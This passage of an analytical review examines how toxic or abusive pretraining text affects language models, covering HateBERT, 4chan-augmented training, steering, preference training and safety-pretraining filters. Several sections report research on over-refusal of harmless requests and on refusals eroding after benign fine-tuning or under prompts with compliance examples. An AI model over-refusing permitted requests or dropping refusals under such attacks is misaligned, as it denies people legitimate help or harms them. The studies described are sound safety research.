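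The random tweets are a weaker control than they look, because hateful tweets were common in the collection. When the researchers labelled 2,000 random tweets in each language, they judged 37% of the Marathi tweets and 40% of the Hindi tweets hateful. A million random tweets would therefore include several hundred thousand hateful ones. The least hateful set avoids this problem, and it also beat the most hateful set on four tests.

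The study does not overturn the HateBERT result. Its models were trained on their million tweets for only two passes, whereas HateBERT was trained on its messages for 100, and most of the differences are about a point or less. HateBERT gained most on AbusEval, which relabelled the same tweets by whether the swearing had a target, and none of the study's tests did this.

Enough labelled examples may make up for less exposure to such text. For the two MahaHate tests, Gokhale and colleagues fine-tuned on only half of the labelled tweets, because the models performed about equally well with all 30,000 in the larger set. Longpre and colleagues found a gap that remained after fine-tuning, but their most strictly filtered model had lost much more text than a final million tweets.

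### HateBERT against newer models

HateBERT did less well in later tests. In *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection*, Masud, Khan and colleagues (2024) used seven English datasets to compare it with plain BERT and with BERTweet, a similar model trained on 850 million tweets. They froze each model and trained only a small classifier on top of it. BERTweet outperformed HateBERT, and plain BERT roughly matched HateBERT when the classifier was larger.

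BERTweet came first on six of the seven datasets when one layer of each model was also trained and each model's best result was kept. HateBERT beat BERT by 1.4 points on the adversarial DynaHate data and by 1.0 on ToxiGen, and the two were within a point of each other elsewhere. BERTweet had an advantage because most of the datasets consist of tweets, and the 850 million tweets it was trained on contain plenty of abuse. The result suggests that a large amount of ordinary social media text, with the abuse left in, is at least as useful as a small amount chosen for being abusive.

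HateBERT looks like an older, specialized tool compared with recent systems. In Mendu and colleagues' 2025 test on web pages, fine-tuned general-purpose models scored slightly higher. In Stranisci and colleagues' 2026 audit, HateBERT flagged far fewer sentences about cisgender and transgender people than three modern guard models did, but this gap doesn't measure accuracy because it partly reflects different definitions and thresholds. Neither study compared HateBERT with the strongest chatbots of 2026.

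The larger change is in how people use these models. HateBERT needs thousands of labelled examples and then applies whatever definition those examples imply, which is why it missed so many insults after training on HatEval. A chatbot can use a definition given in the prompt, along with the rest of the conversation. *Optimus* (2025) describes a toxicity classifier that needs no labelled examples and relies on the refusals of Llama 2's chat models. Meta had hoped that leaving toxic text in the corpus would make Llama 2 useful for classifying hate speech, but this method depends at least as much on the model's safety training. It can also misclassify text because a model may recognize abuse without refusing, or refuse for some other reason.

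### Adding abusive text and removing it

HateBERT's gain doesn't show that filtering out abusive text would lower a model's score on a test like AbusEval by about four points, even if the abusive text accounted for the whole gain.

The main reason is that a model usually learns more from the first examples of anything than from later ones. Suppose a model scores 70 on some test with no abusive messages in its corpus, 78 with a million and 80 with two million. Adding the first million raises the score by eight points, but filtering out the second million lowers it by only two. BERT started near the bottom of such a curve because it was trained on Wikipedia and published books, which contain few forum quarrels. A model trained on a web corpus probably starts much higher, even after filtering.

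HateBERT's gain may also depend on timing. The model was trained on its abusive messages repeatedly, just before fine-tuning. In a normal corpus, the same messages would be scattered among billions of other documents, and the model might encounter each of them only once. Repeated training on them at the end could have a stronger effect than including them in ordinary pretraining. If so, removing them from a pretraining corpus would do less harm than HateBERT's gain implies.

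Other differences suggest the opposite. Caselli and colleagues only added abusive comments, whereas a toxicity filter discards whole documents, including their harmless text. Removal could therefore harm a model more than adding a few million insults would help it. A model that sees insults only at the end of its training may also understand them less well than one trained on them throughout, alongside apologies, jokes and complaints.

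Measuring the harm from removing vulgar and offensive text requires comparing models pretrained with and without it, as Longpre and colleagues did. To measure the benefit of adding abusive text during pretraining, researchers need to mix controlled amounts into an otherwise fixed corpus. Li and colleagues tried this with posts from the forum 4chan.

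## Adding 4chan posts to a small model

4chan is an anonymous forum with very little moderation. Li and colleagues pretrained a series of small models on C4, adding more 4chan text each time while keeping the amount of C4 the same. They expected the additions to make the base models more toxic but easier to detoxify. They argue that developers should judge a corpus by the finished model, because few people now use a base model without post-training.

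Earlier research had suggested that post-training teaches a model to bypass its ability to write toxic text but doesn't erase that ability, and that later fine-tuning can easily bring it back. If the ability remains, a clear internal representation of toxicity might help developers control it.

### Superposition and entanglement

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space, so medical text might move the point one way and French text another. Because a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, and researchers call the resulting overlap superposition.

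When the directions for two concepts overlap, steering a model away from one can also steer it away from the other. In steering, developers strengthen or weaken a trait by shifting the model's activations as it generates text. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap, and is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. If the directions for toxicity and medicine have a cosine of 0.8, pushing the activations five units away from toxicity also pushes them four units away from medicine. With a cosine of 0.2, the same push moves them only one unit away from medicine.

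Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all j ≠ i

Here v(i) is the unit vector in the direction of feature i, so the dot product of two of these vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. We take the absolute value because features with opposite directions are just as entangled. Weakening one would strengthen the other.

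If N features share M dimensions, and N is larger than M, some overlap is unavoidable. A result called the Welch bound gives a minimum for the most entangled feature:

max E ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

For three features in a plane, the bound is √(1/4), or 0.5, which three lines at 60 degrees to each other reach. For 12 features in four dimensions, the case Li and colleagues studied, it is √(8/44), or 0.43.

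They treat 0.43 as the minimum average entanglement, but the bound strictly applies to the most entangled feature. Twelve directions in four dimensions can't quite reach it, because every pair would have to be at the same angle, and that is possible for at most six lines. A value of 0.5 is possible, for example with the 12 directions that combine two of the four axes equally.

### The toy experiment

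To test whether rare features are more entangled, Li and colleagues trained a four-layer model whose activations had only four numbers. Its training text came from three artificial generators that cycled through the same four symbols according to different rules. Each generator could produce four sequences, which gave 12 features in all.

One generator was made rarer than the others, and ten models were trained at each level of rarity. When that generator contributed little text, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, the entanglement of its features dropped sharply and approached the average for the other features, about 0.8.

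The result supports the idea that scarce training text leaves a concept without a clear direction of its own. However, extra text only made the rare features about as distinct as the common ones. The sequences were also designed to be unrelated, whereas toxicity is related to anger, sex and politics. A model that represents insults and anger similarly may therefore have learned a real connection between them.

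### The training runs

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues raised the proportion of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models with different random seeds at each level. The total text grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens.

Li and colleagues call their model Olmo-1B, after an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, but describe it as having 24 layers and a width of 1,024. The released model has 16 layers and a width of 2,048, according to *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024). If Li and colleagues' description is right, their model has about 350 million parameters by the usual rule of thumb, rather than a billion.

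Li and colleagues' models trained on only about 1% as much text as the released model, which used two trillion tokens. They averaged 51% to 52% on eight standard tests of reasoning and general knowledge, compared with 60% for the released model, though the scoring may have differed.

The 4chan text did little harm to general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 31.2% with no 4chan to 32.8% at the 20% level, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. The models all trained on the same number of tokens, so a larger amount of training text can't explain the rise. But random guessing scores 25%, so these models are weak, and differences of a point or so between them don't mean much.

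### Recognizing toxic statements

Li and colleagues tested recognition by showing each base model four worked examples and asking whether a statement from ToxiGen was toxic. Accuracy improved steadily as the share of 4chan posts in the training data grew, though they published the scores only in a chart. Longpre and colleagues had also found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognizing toxicity, even after fine-tuning.

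Li and colleagues then compared the internal activations of a model trained only on C4 with those of a model whose training data was 25% 4chan posts. For each attention head (a component that gathers information from earlier words), they trained a probe to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. They used four-fifths of a set of 8,960 statements for training and the rest for testing.

The probes were slightly more accurate on average in the 4chan model, by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval, p = 0.0002). At the middle of that interval, a typical probe labelled about 17 more of the 1,792 statements correctly. The low p-value means that chance differences between heads are unlikely to explain the gap, but the comparison covers only two models and gives little idea of how much the gap would vary if someone retrained them.

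Li and colleagues emphasize the most accurate heads more than the average accuracy. The 4chan model had more heads with high accuracy, and these matter most for steering because the steering method changes only the 30 most accurate heads.

"When Bad Data Leads to Good Models" concludes that toxicity is less entangled with other features in the models trained on 4chan posts. However, it calculates entanglement only for the toy model. For the 4chan models, it reports probe accuracy, which measures how well a direction separates toxic from harmless statements. A direction can separate them very well and still overlap with the direction for politics.

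The researchers also examined the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction and counted about 6 toxic ones for the C4 model and 11 for the 4chan model. The C4 model's list includes "hate" and "fool", but also "gnu" and "WorldCat". The 4chan model's list includes "stupid" and "mock", but also "nearby" and "helm".

Both lists include names for groups of people, with "gay" on the first and "Jew" and "Jews" on the second, so each model's toxicity direction may partly represent who gets abused online. Steering a model away from that direction could make it avoid not only insulting Jewish people but also mentioning them.

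### Steering the models

Li and colleagues gave the models 3,000 openings from ToxiGen and 3,000 from Gehman and colleagues' RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the continuations with Perspective on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared the untreated models with models steered at three strengths. They also tried a prompt that began, "Ensure all outputs are respectful, unbiased, and free from toxic content". To check for side effects, they measured loss on general web text.

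| Treatment | C4 only: ToxiGen | C4 only: RealToxicityPrompts | C4 only: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
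| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering or the prompt, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the C4 model. Weak steering lowered its ToxiGen score from 49.5 to 16.3, but lowered the C4 model's only from 41.4 to 36.3. The prompt also worked better on the 4chan model.

Strong steering almost eliminated toxic output from the 4chan model, but raised its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, nearly doubling its perplexity from about 14 to 25. A model damaged that badly may score low on toxicity partly because it no longer writes coherent insults.

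Comparing the two models' toxicity at similar losses is fairer. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model had a large advantage. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the strongly steered C4 model and had a much lower loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, its advantage was smaller and disappeared under heavier steering. The C4 model reached a toxicity score of 13.3 at a loss of 2.88, and the 4chan model reached 14.3 at a loss of 2.85.

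The difference between the two tests may come from how Li and colleagues chose the steering directions. They trained their probes on ToxiGen, and if they took the directions from those probes, steering would work best on ToxiGen prompts.

The losses also don't fit the entanglement explanation well. If toxicity overlapped less with other concepts in the 4chan model, steering should have raised its loss less. Weak steering raised the loss by 0.03 in both models, but medium steering raised it by 0.23 in the 4chan model and 0.12 in the C4 model. This isn't conclusive, because the same strength setting may move the two models' activations by different distances.

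With strong steering, the 4chan model also resisted adversarial prompts somewhat better than the C4 model did.

### Fine-tuning and preference training

Developers rely far more on fine-tuning than on steering, so the results for ordinary post-training matter more in practice. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that steering was much less effective than simple prompting or fine-tuning on the AxBench benchmark.

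Li and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make it favor the better one. Their pairs came from UltraFeedback, a general collection that covers much more than toxicity.

| 4chan share | Fine-tuning: ToxiGen | Fine-tuning: RealToxicityPrompts | Fine-tuning: loss | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RealToxicityPrompts | DPO: loss |
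|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 2.69 | 33.9 | 19.9 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 2.73 | 26.9 | 13.2 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 2.75 | 29.3 | 16.0 | 2.75 |

Before fine-tuning, the 10% model was more toxic than the C4 model by eight points on ToxiGen and 15 points on RealToxicityPrompts. After fine-tuning, it was about two points less toxic than the C4 model.

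Preference training produced a much bigger gap. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 10% model scored 13.0 and the C4 model 29.7, though their losses were almost the same. This is better evidence for the value of the 4chan text than the steering results, since preference training is common and had few side effects.

### The reversal above 10%

With steering, toxicity was lowest in the models trained on 10% 4chan data. It rose with more 4chan data but stayed below that of the C4 model. After fine-tuning or preference training, toxicity was lowest at 10% or 15%, depending on the test.

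Li and colleagues don't explain the reversal, and it is hard to reconcile with their account. Recognition kept improving above 10%, and their probe results came from the 25% model. If steering depended only on how well a model represented toxicity, the 25% model should have been the easiest to steer. It may have had such a strong tendency to write abuse that the same amount of steering no longer offset it, or it may have learned more varieties of abuse than a single direction could capture.

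### Toxic text or forum talk

Li and colleagues treat C4 as almost completely clean and 4chan as almost completely toxic. Their 4chan text came from *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020). For that paper, Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues collected 134.5 million posts from the forum's "Politically Incorrect" board between 2016 and 2019 and scored them with Perspective.

Perspective, the measure that Li and colleagues use, scored only 37% of the posts in their source above 0.5 for toxicity, so by that measure most were not toxic. The figure was 27% for severe toxicity, a score that is less sensitive to positive uses of swear words. Some of the posts that passed only the first threshold may contain casual or friendly swearing. *Is it a Qoincidence?* (2020), a study of the forum Voat, acknowledges that Perspective misses some misspelled abuse, so 37% may be too low.

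The posts also added a new register to the training data. People on 4chan write short replies full of slang, such as "anon" for another poster and "kek" for a laugh. They argue about elections and comment on pictures, which a text-only model can't process.

The posts' subject matter was also distinctive. Papasavva and colleagues used software to find names in the posts, and 12.5% mentioned a national, religious or political group. ToxiGen consists entirely of statements about minority groups, so a model might do better on it after reading a lot of text about such groups, whether or not the text is hostile.

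No run added polite informal text or civil discussion of the same groups, so the experiment can't separate the effect of toxicity from those of informality and subject matter.

Two experiments described earlier give conflicting hints. Harmless Reddit text did not improve toxicity recognition in Wang and colleagues' probes, which suggests that informality alone isn't enough. But in Gokhale and colleagues' tests, the least hateful tweets usually gave better results than the most hateful ones.

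A better control would be easy to build because Papasavva and colleagues published a toxicity score with every post that contains text. Researchers could train one model on high-scoring posts and another on the same quantity of low-scoring ones. Both models would learn the board's slang and common subjects. The low-scoring posts would still include some coded hostility, but exposure to open abuse would be by far the largest difference between the models.

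*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) suggests another control. Its researchers had Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 rewrite discussions from the same 4chan dataset to remove the toxicity. The rewritten text scored as less toxic than conversations Gemini wrote from scratch. Training on it would control for subject matter but probably not for register, because an AI system asked to remove toxicity from a forum argument is likely to remove slang as well.

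*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) removed the toxic sentences, 3.39% of the total, from a small training corpus. The resulting model was less biased but performed slightly worse. As a control, the study trained another model with the same number of harmless sentences removed instead. This model had the same drop in performance but not the same drop in bias, so the lost performance came from having less text and the reduced bias came from removing toxicity. Li and colleagues ran no equivalent control with harmless additions.

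### A register that is easy to suppress

Informality might also explain why the 4chan models were easier to detoxify. A model that learned most of its insults from 4chan would associate them with the forum's slang and short, combative replies. Training that pushed it towards ordinary prose would remove many of the insults too, even if the model had no better concept of toxicity. A C4 model would have learned its few insults from novels, reviews and news reports, so a change of style would remove fewer of them.

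Castillo and colleagues describe a similar mechanism in a simplified example. A model trained on both Wikipedia and Reddit has to infer from the preceding text which source it is continuing. A few Reddit-style sentences can be enough to put it into a "Reddit mode".

This explanation fits the preference training results. UltraFeedback mostly rewards helpful, well-written answers, so training on it probably moves any model towards an assistant's polite prose. The training barely changed the C4 model's toxicity, but it left the 10% model with less than half the C4 model's score on RealToxicityPrompts. The explanation is still a guess, because Li and colleagues did not measure how formal the output was.

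If it is right, detoxification may have removed the models' banter along with their abuse. This wouldn't show up in the loss figures, which come from web pages in OpenWebText rather than forum conversations. Researchers could check by measuring loss separately on friendly and hostile forum posts. They could also have the steered model continue a text message that begins "You lucky bastard". If it can no longer continue the message in a warm, casual way, the steering has suppressed a register as well as toxicity.

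The recognition tests, which use ToxiGen, also don't measure how well the models understand casual insults. The 4chan models may have become better at this, since their training text was full of such insults.

### The filtered baseline and the automatic scorer

C4 is already filtered, so the experiment shows the effect of adding toxic text to cleaned data. It doesn't compare filtered text with an ordinary web crawl.

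If 37% of the 4chan text is toxic, toxic 4chan text makes up just under 4% of a corpus that is 10% 4chan. That share falls within Mendu and colleagues' estimate for large web corpora, though they define toxicity differently and count pages rather than posts. The best mixture in the experiment may therefore have been about as toxic as an uncleaned crawl. If so, a developer could get much of the benefit by filtering less instead of adding 4chan text. Li and colleagues did not train a model on an uncleaned crawl or test any level between 0% and 5%.

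The 10% model also trained on roughly two billion more tokens than the C4 model. More text usually helps a small model, but the extra tokens probably don't explain much here, because the 10% model predicted general web text slightly worse than the C4 model did.

The scoring is a bigger uncertainty, because Li and colleagues relied on Perspective to judge every continuation. Papasavva and colleagues note that the board uses a lot of coded language, so a steered model might have replaced open insults with hostile slang that Perspective doesn't recognize. Perspective could also have flagged harmless text, as it did in DeepMind's experiment. Without human ratings, it is unclear which model these errors would favor.

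Results at a larger scale are scarce. The group frzr-labs continued the pretraining of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on more than two million threads from the same 4chan dataset. The model's MMLU score fell from 74.3% to 72.4%, and its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 56.3% to 48.5%. The group trained the model on 4chan alone at the end of its training, rather than on a mixture throughout, so these losses don't contradict the small MMLU gains that Li and colleagues found. The group published no tests of toxicity recognition or detoxification.

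### Replies from 2025 and 2026

No direct replication appears to have been published by December 2026, but several studies test related claims.

*IF-GUIDE* (2025) takes the opposite approach. It estimates which tokens in the training text make a model more toxic and suppresses their influence during training. This reduced toxicity by up to ten times compared with uncensored models, and by up to three times compared with standard methods such as DPO. The results show that developers can make a model much less toxic without adding toxic text, but they measure only what models write, not whether toxic text helps models recognize abuse.

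*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) supports keeping some harmful content in training data. It found that models benefited from stories in which an AI system considers doing something wrong and decides against it, and it describes this as consistent with evidence that toxic text helps models represent bad behavior. But these stories present the bad option alongside a reason to reject it, which 4chan posts rarely do.

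Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering makes a model harder to control in a different domain, medicine. *Deep Ignorance* had already suggested that the benefit of bad data applies only to behavioral tendencies. They fine-tuned chat models with 1.8 billion parameters to refuse medical questions and answer all others. A model pretrained with individual medical words hidden refused about twice as many held-out medical questions as an unfiltered model, and hardly any more ordinary questions. A model pretrained without whole medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

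Toxicity filters usually remove whole documents, so the second model is the closer comparison. Rathi and Radford also think the first model relied on medical words being unfamiliar, a cue that toxic text rarely provides.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ran the most carefully controlled of these studies, *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They made six copies of a partly trained OLMo model with a billion parameters and trained each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics, or "safety text" made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. They then gave all six copies identical post-training, repeated with three random seeds.

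After supervised fine-tuning, the copies trained on web pages and on safety text refused harmful requests about equally often. Preference training then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the copy trained on web pages and by 24.0 in the one trained on safety text. The other kinds of text did little or nothing to limit the drop. As Li and colleagues had argued, pretraining text can affect how a model responds to later training, even when earlier tests show no difference.

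The two studies also show why toxic output and refusal need separate measurements. Both trained models on preference pairs from UltraFeedback. This training made the 4chan models in Li and colleagues' experiment much less toxic, but it made every copy in Lu and colleagues' experiment less likely to refuse harmful requests.

The safety text helped only when it came at the very end of pretraining, and it had almost no effect when it was a few hundredths of a percent of the size of the preceding text. Li and colleagues added 4chan posts at a single stage and in much larger proportions, so their results can't show whether a small amount added late would have been enough.

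## Training on safe text only, or rewriting the rest

Li and colleagues found that adding 4chan posts to a model's training data made the model easier to detoxify. If toxic text helps in this way, a model trained only on very clean text should be at a disadvantage. Maini, Goyal and colleagues tested this in *Safety Pretraining* (2025), using models with 1.7 billion parameters. They also tested three alternatives to deleting unsafe text: rewriting it, turning it into examples of refusal, and keeping it with a warning attached.

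All the models learned mainly from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, along with programming questions, mathematics and synthetic text.

### Scoring pages from 0 to 5

The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). They then scored the rest of the corpus with both a small classifier trained on those scores and the open model Qwen 2.5 7B. They used the higher of the two scores for each page because they preferred losing some harmless pages to missing unsafe ones.

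The instructions describe the language to expect at each level.

| Score | Language |
|---|---|
| 0 | Respectful, with no profanity, slurs or derogatory terms |
| 1 | Mild profanity such as "damn", or slang |
| 2 | Minor personal insults or sarcastic remarks |
| 3 | Insults or stereotypes about social groups, without aggressive intent |
| 4 | Strong profanity, slurs or aggressive terms aimed at people |
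| 5 | Hate speech, violent threats or calls to act against people |

A page also gets points for its subject matter, with 1 for a passing reference to alcohol and 2 for a brief mention of politics or religion.

A corpus limited to pages that score 0 therefore loses much more than abuse, including slang and sarcasm, which this scale rates as worse than mild swearing. "You lucky bastard, congratulations" would score at least 1. By these criteria, this is one of the most thorough removals of informal language that anyone has tested. The actual change was probably smaller, because FineWeb-Edu favors educational pages, so even the raw data contained little banter.

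The scoring also shows how easily an automated filter can misread tone. One candidate scorer, Llama 3.1 8B, gave 4 points to a blog post about motorized sunglasses that opens with a joke about the last days before the earth is "consumed in a merciful ball of fire". Its stated reason was "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". Maini and colleagues used Qwen for the final scores after finding that the Llama models exaggerated risks. But their final combination still scored too many harmless pages above 0, so some jokes probably disappeared along with the abusive text.

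The classifiers needed toxic text to learn from, and FineWeb contained so little that the team added 9,000 toxic examples from 4chan, ToxiGen and a set of online comments.

### Rewriting, refusing and tagging

For pages that scored from 1 to 3, Maini and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write a new version for middle school students, in a form such as a podcast script, a textbook chapter or a conversation between a parent and a child. They told the model to keep all the main ideas, explain why any sensitive idea was sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. One original page shows a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, with a bare caption and an empty comment section. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that it is a painful part of the country's history.

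Rewriting of this kind keeps the subject but discards the register. A model can learn from a rewritten page that lynchings happened and why they were wrong. If the original is a forum quarrel, the rewritten page can explain that name-calling hurts people, but it can't show how the quarrel sounded.

The rule about single sentences is especially harmful to a model's grasp of tone. "Glad you're in one piece, you daft bastard" is friendly only because of what comes before it, so it would fail a test that ignores context. Sarcasm has the same problem. The rule therefore excludes the passages from which a model could learn that context changes what a remark means.

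The team turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which a user makes a request based on the harmful text, and an assistant politely declines and explains why. They then converted these dialogues into short educational articles, which they call moral education data.

The last method, tagging, keeps the unsafe text. The researchers inserted a marker meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random points in unsafe passages, so the model learned to expect it near such text. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure compares several possible continuations and drops the half most likely to be followed by the marker. Of these methods, only tagging lets a model read the original wording, so only tagging could teach it much about how people insult or tease each other.

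### The ablation

Maini and colleagues ran an ablation, adding or removing parts of their method one at a time to test them. They trained a model on each data mixture and gave every model nearly the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning like this often weakens a model's refusals, even though the data has nothing to do with safety.

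The table gives the attack success rate after the mathematics training, averaged over standard sets of harmful requests, and the average score on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Pretraining data | Attack success (%) | General tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8 | 42.8 |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6 | 43.5 |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1 | not given |
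| Plus moral education | 20.0 | 42.9 |
| Plus tags | 8.4 | not given |

The model trained only on the safest pages complied with more harmful requests than the one trained on raw data. Adding rewritten pages lowered the compliance rate by ten percentage points, to five points below the raw-data model's. The refusal dialogues lowered it further, which is unsurprising because they directly train the behavior being tested. Tags helped much more during pretraining than afterwards. When the researchers used them only in fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 30%.

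The comparison between the first two rows matters most here because only it isolates the effect of deletion. A five-point gap between a single pair of models is suggestive at best. A difference in general ability doesn't explain the gap, however, because the two models did equally well on the general tests.

*Deep Ignorance*, a paper by researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports mixed results from several attacks on two models from *Safety Pretraining*. One model was trained on the raw data and the other on data with unsafe text deleted. After both were fine-tuned on thousands of harmful requests with compliant answers, the filtered model was, if anything, slightly more resistant than the raw-data model. It was much more vulnerable when the prompt contained examples of compliance.

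### Refusal is not recognition

The model trained on the safest pages lost its refusals more easily than the other models did during the mathematics training. Maini and colleagues suggest that it had never seen unsafe patterns and so failed to learn how to respond to them. But by the time of the test, it had seen many harmful requests in post-training and had learned to refuse them, since the paper reports near-zero attack success for all the models before the mathematics training.

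The ablation therefore measures how durable refusals are. A model may recognize that a request is harmful and comply anyway. The test requests are also often polite, so the results provide almost no evidence of how well a model understands insults.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

Another of the paper's tests, PHTest, comes closer to measuring a model's grasp of intent. It is a collection of harmless requests that touch on harmful or controversial subjects. The grading instructions mention two such cases, killing time at an airport and smashing a piñata. To respond well, a model has to work out what the person wants instead of reacting to "killing" or "smashing".

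The researchers sampled 300 of these requests and had GPT-4o-mini classify each model's answers as helpful, unhelpful, partly refused or fully refused. They conclude that their full recipe did not make the model less helpful and may have made it more helpful. In the paper's introduction, however, they mention "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal".

PHTest scores mean little without the results on harmful requests, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score. Refusing everything would likewise let a model resist every attack. Only a model that does well on both tests can be separating harmful requests from harmless ones. According to the paper, the full recipe achieved this, with attack success falling sharply and refusals of harmless requests rising little or not at all.

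The PHTest results are some evidence that rewritten text, refusals and moral explanations help a model judge what a person wants. They are weaker evidence about deletion, because the paper discusses them only for the full recipe, not for the model trained on the safest pages alone. The sample is also small. If a model refuses 10% of 300 requests, the margin of error is more than three percentage points either way. The test includes the figure of speech "killing time", but no banter, sarcasm or quoted insults.

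### Whether the amounts of text matched

A model trained on less text may do worse for that reason alone. The paper doesn't give a token count for each model in the ablation, but they probably trained on equal totals. The model card, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, gives a limit of 600 billion training tokens for the final model, and locuslab's *Artifacts released with Safety Pretraining* lists several other versions with "600B" in their names, including one whose name refers to raw data. This evidence doesn't cover the model trained only on the safest pages.

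If every model was trained on 600 billion tokens, the one limited to the safest pages must have repeated more text, because it had a smaller pool. The models with rewritten pages could draw on about 100 billion tokens of new synthetic text. Part of the benefit of rewriting could therefore come from having more fresh, clearly written prose, whatever its subject. The ablation doesn't include a model trained on the same quantity of rewritten harmless pages, which would have settled the question.

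### Knowledge and tendencies

*Deep Ignorance* is the strongest evidence that deletion can work. It reports an attempt to pretrain models with 6.9 billion parameters without teaching them biology that could help someone make a weapon.

The filter worked in two stages. The first flagged any document that contained at least two technical terms from a list, and the second used a classifier to select which flagged documents to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main corpus. The comparison controls well for the quantity of training data because all the models trained on 550 billion tokens, which meant repeating a little of the data for the filtered models.

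The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about the removed biology, leaving out any that other models could answer from the choices alone. The unfiltered model got 43.2% right, and the two filtered models got 34.7% and 33.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. Filtering barely reduced the models' general knowledge.

The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

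These results seem to conflict with those of Maini and colleagues and of Li and colleagues, who both found that removing bad text could make a model less safe. *Deep Ignorance* responds with the distinction, mentioned earlier, between precise scientific knowledge and tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests, that don't depend on any particular knowledge. The paper speculates that exposure to bad text makes models safer only with respect to such tendencies, but the researchers tested this directly only by attacking the two small models from *Safety Pretraining*.

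### Whether recognizing tone is a kind of knowledge

The ability to recognize tone doesn't fit neatly into either category, but it is closer to knowledge than to a tendency in that a model either can or can't tell that a remark is sarcastic, whatever it is inclined to do.

That is a problem for anyone who wants to use a filtered model to moderate a forum. The biology filter worked because models learn little about subjects they have hardly read about. Its developers wanted that ignorance, but a moderator needs to know how people insult each other. The more the ability to recognize tone depends on reading examples, as knowledge of biology does, the more a thorough filter should impair it.

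Some of what a moderator needs to know is precise. On 4chan, for example, "kek" means a laugh, and a model can't work that out from the spelling if the word was missing from its training data. A strict filter could remove nearly every page that uses such a term. A developer could easily repair the damage, though, by putting a glossary in the prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, models whose training data had been filtered to remove certain biology still answered questions about it well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer.

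No document states the rule for telling a friendly "bastard" from a hostile one. People learn the difference from novels, films, sports reports and years of hearing others talk, and a model presumably has to learn it from a similarly wide range of text. A filter aimed at swearing would remove many of the best examples but leave others, such as friends teasing each other without swearing, so it would probably make a model somewhat worse at judging tone.

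A glossary would also help less here, because the hard part is applying the definition. A prompt can explain that friends sometimes insult each other affectionately, but the model still has to infer whether the two people in a given exchange are friends.

The 28-model experiment is consistent with this account. Models trained on moderately filtered text were only slightly worse at detecting abuse, and fine-tuning on labelled examples did not eliminate the difference. But the experiment tested whether models could recognise offensive text, so it provides only indirect evidence about tone.

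### Hiding words instead of documents

A developer can filter parts of a document instead of keeping or deleting all of it. Rathi and Radford filtered medical text one token at a time, using two methods. The first, loss masking, leaves the medical words in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. The second replaces each medical word with a blank marker, so the word never reaches the model.

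Both methods leave the surrounding text in place, which would matter a great deal for offensive language. Suppose a filter applied them to "bastard" in the cycling thread. With the blank marker, the model would still read "Glad you're in one piece, you daft", followed by a gap, and could learn that friends write to each other like this. With loss masking, the word would also stay in the model's input, but the model wouldn't be trained to write it.

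Rathi and Radford mention as a possible drawback of loss masking that the model may still form a useful representation of the masked words. That is a problem if the aim is to make a model ignorant of medicine, though it would help a developer who wants a model to understand swearing but seldom swear. Wang and colleagues' Reddit experiment supports this possibility, since their model became better at recognizing toxic comments even though its training penalized it for predicting the most toxic ones.

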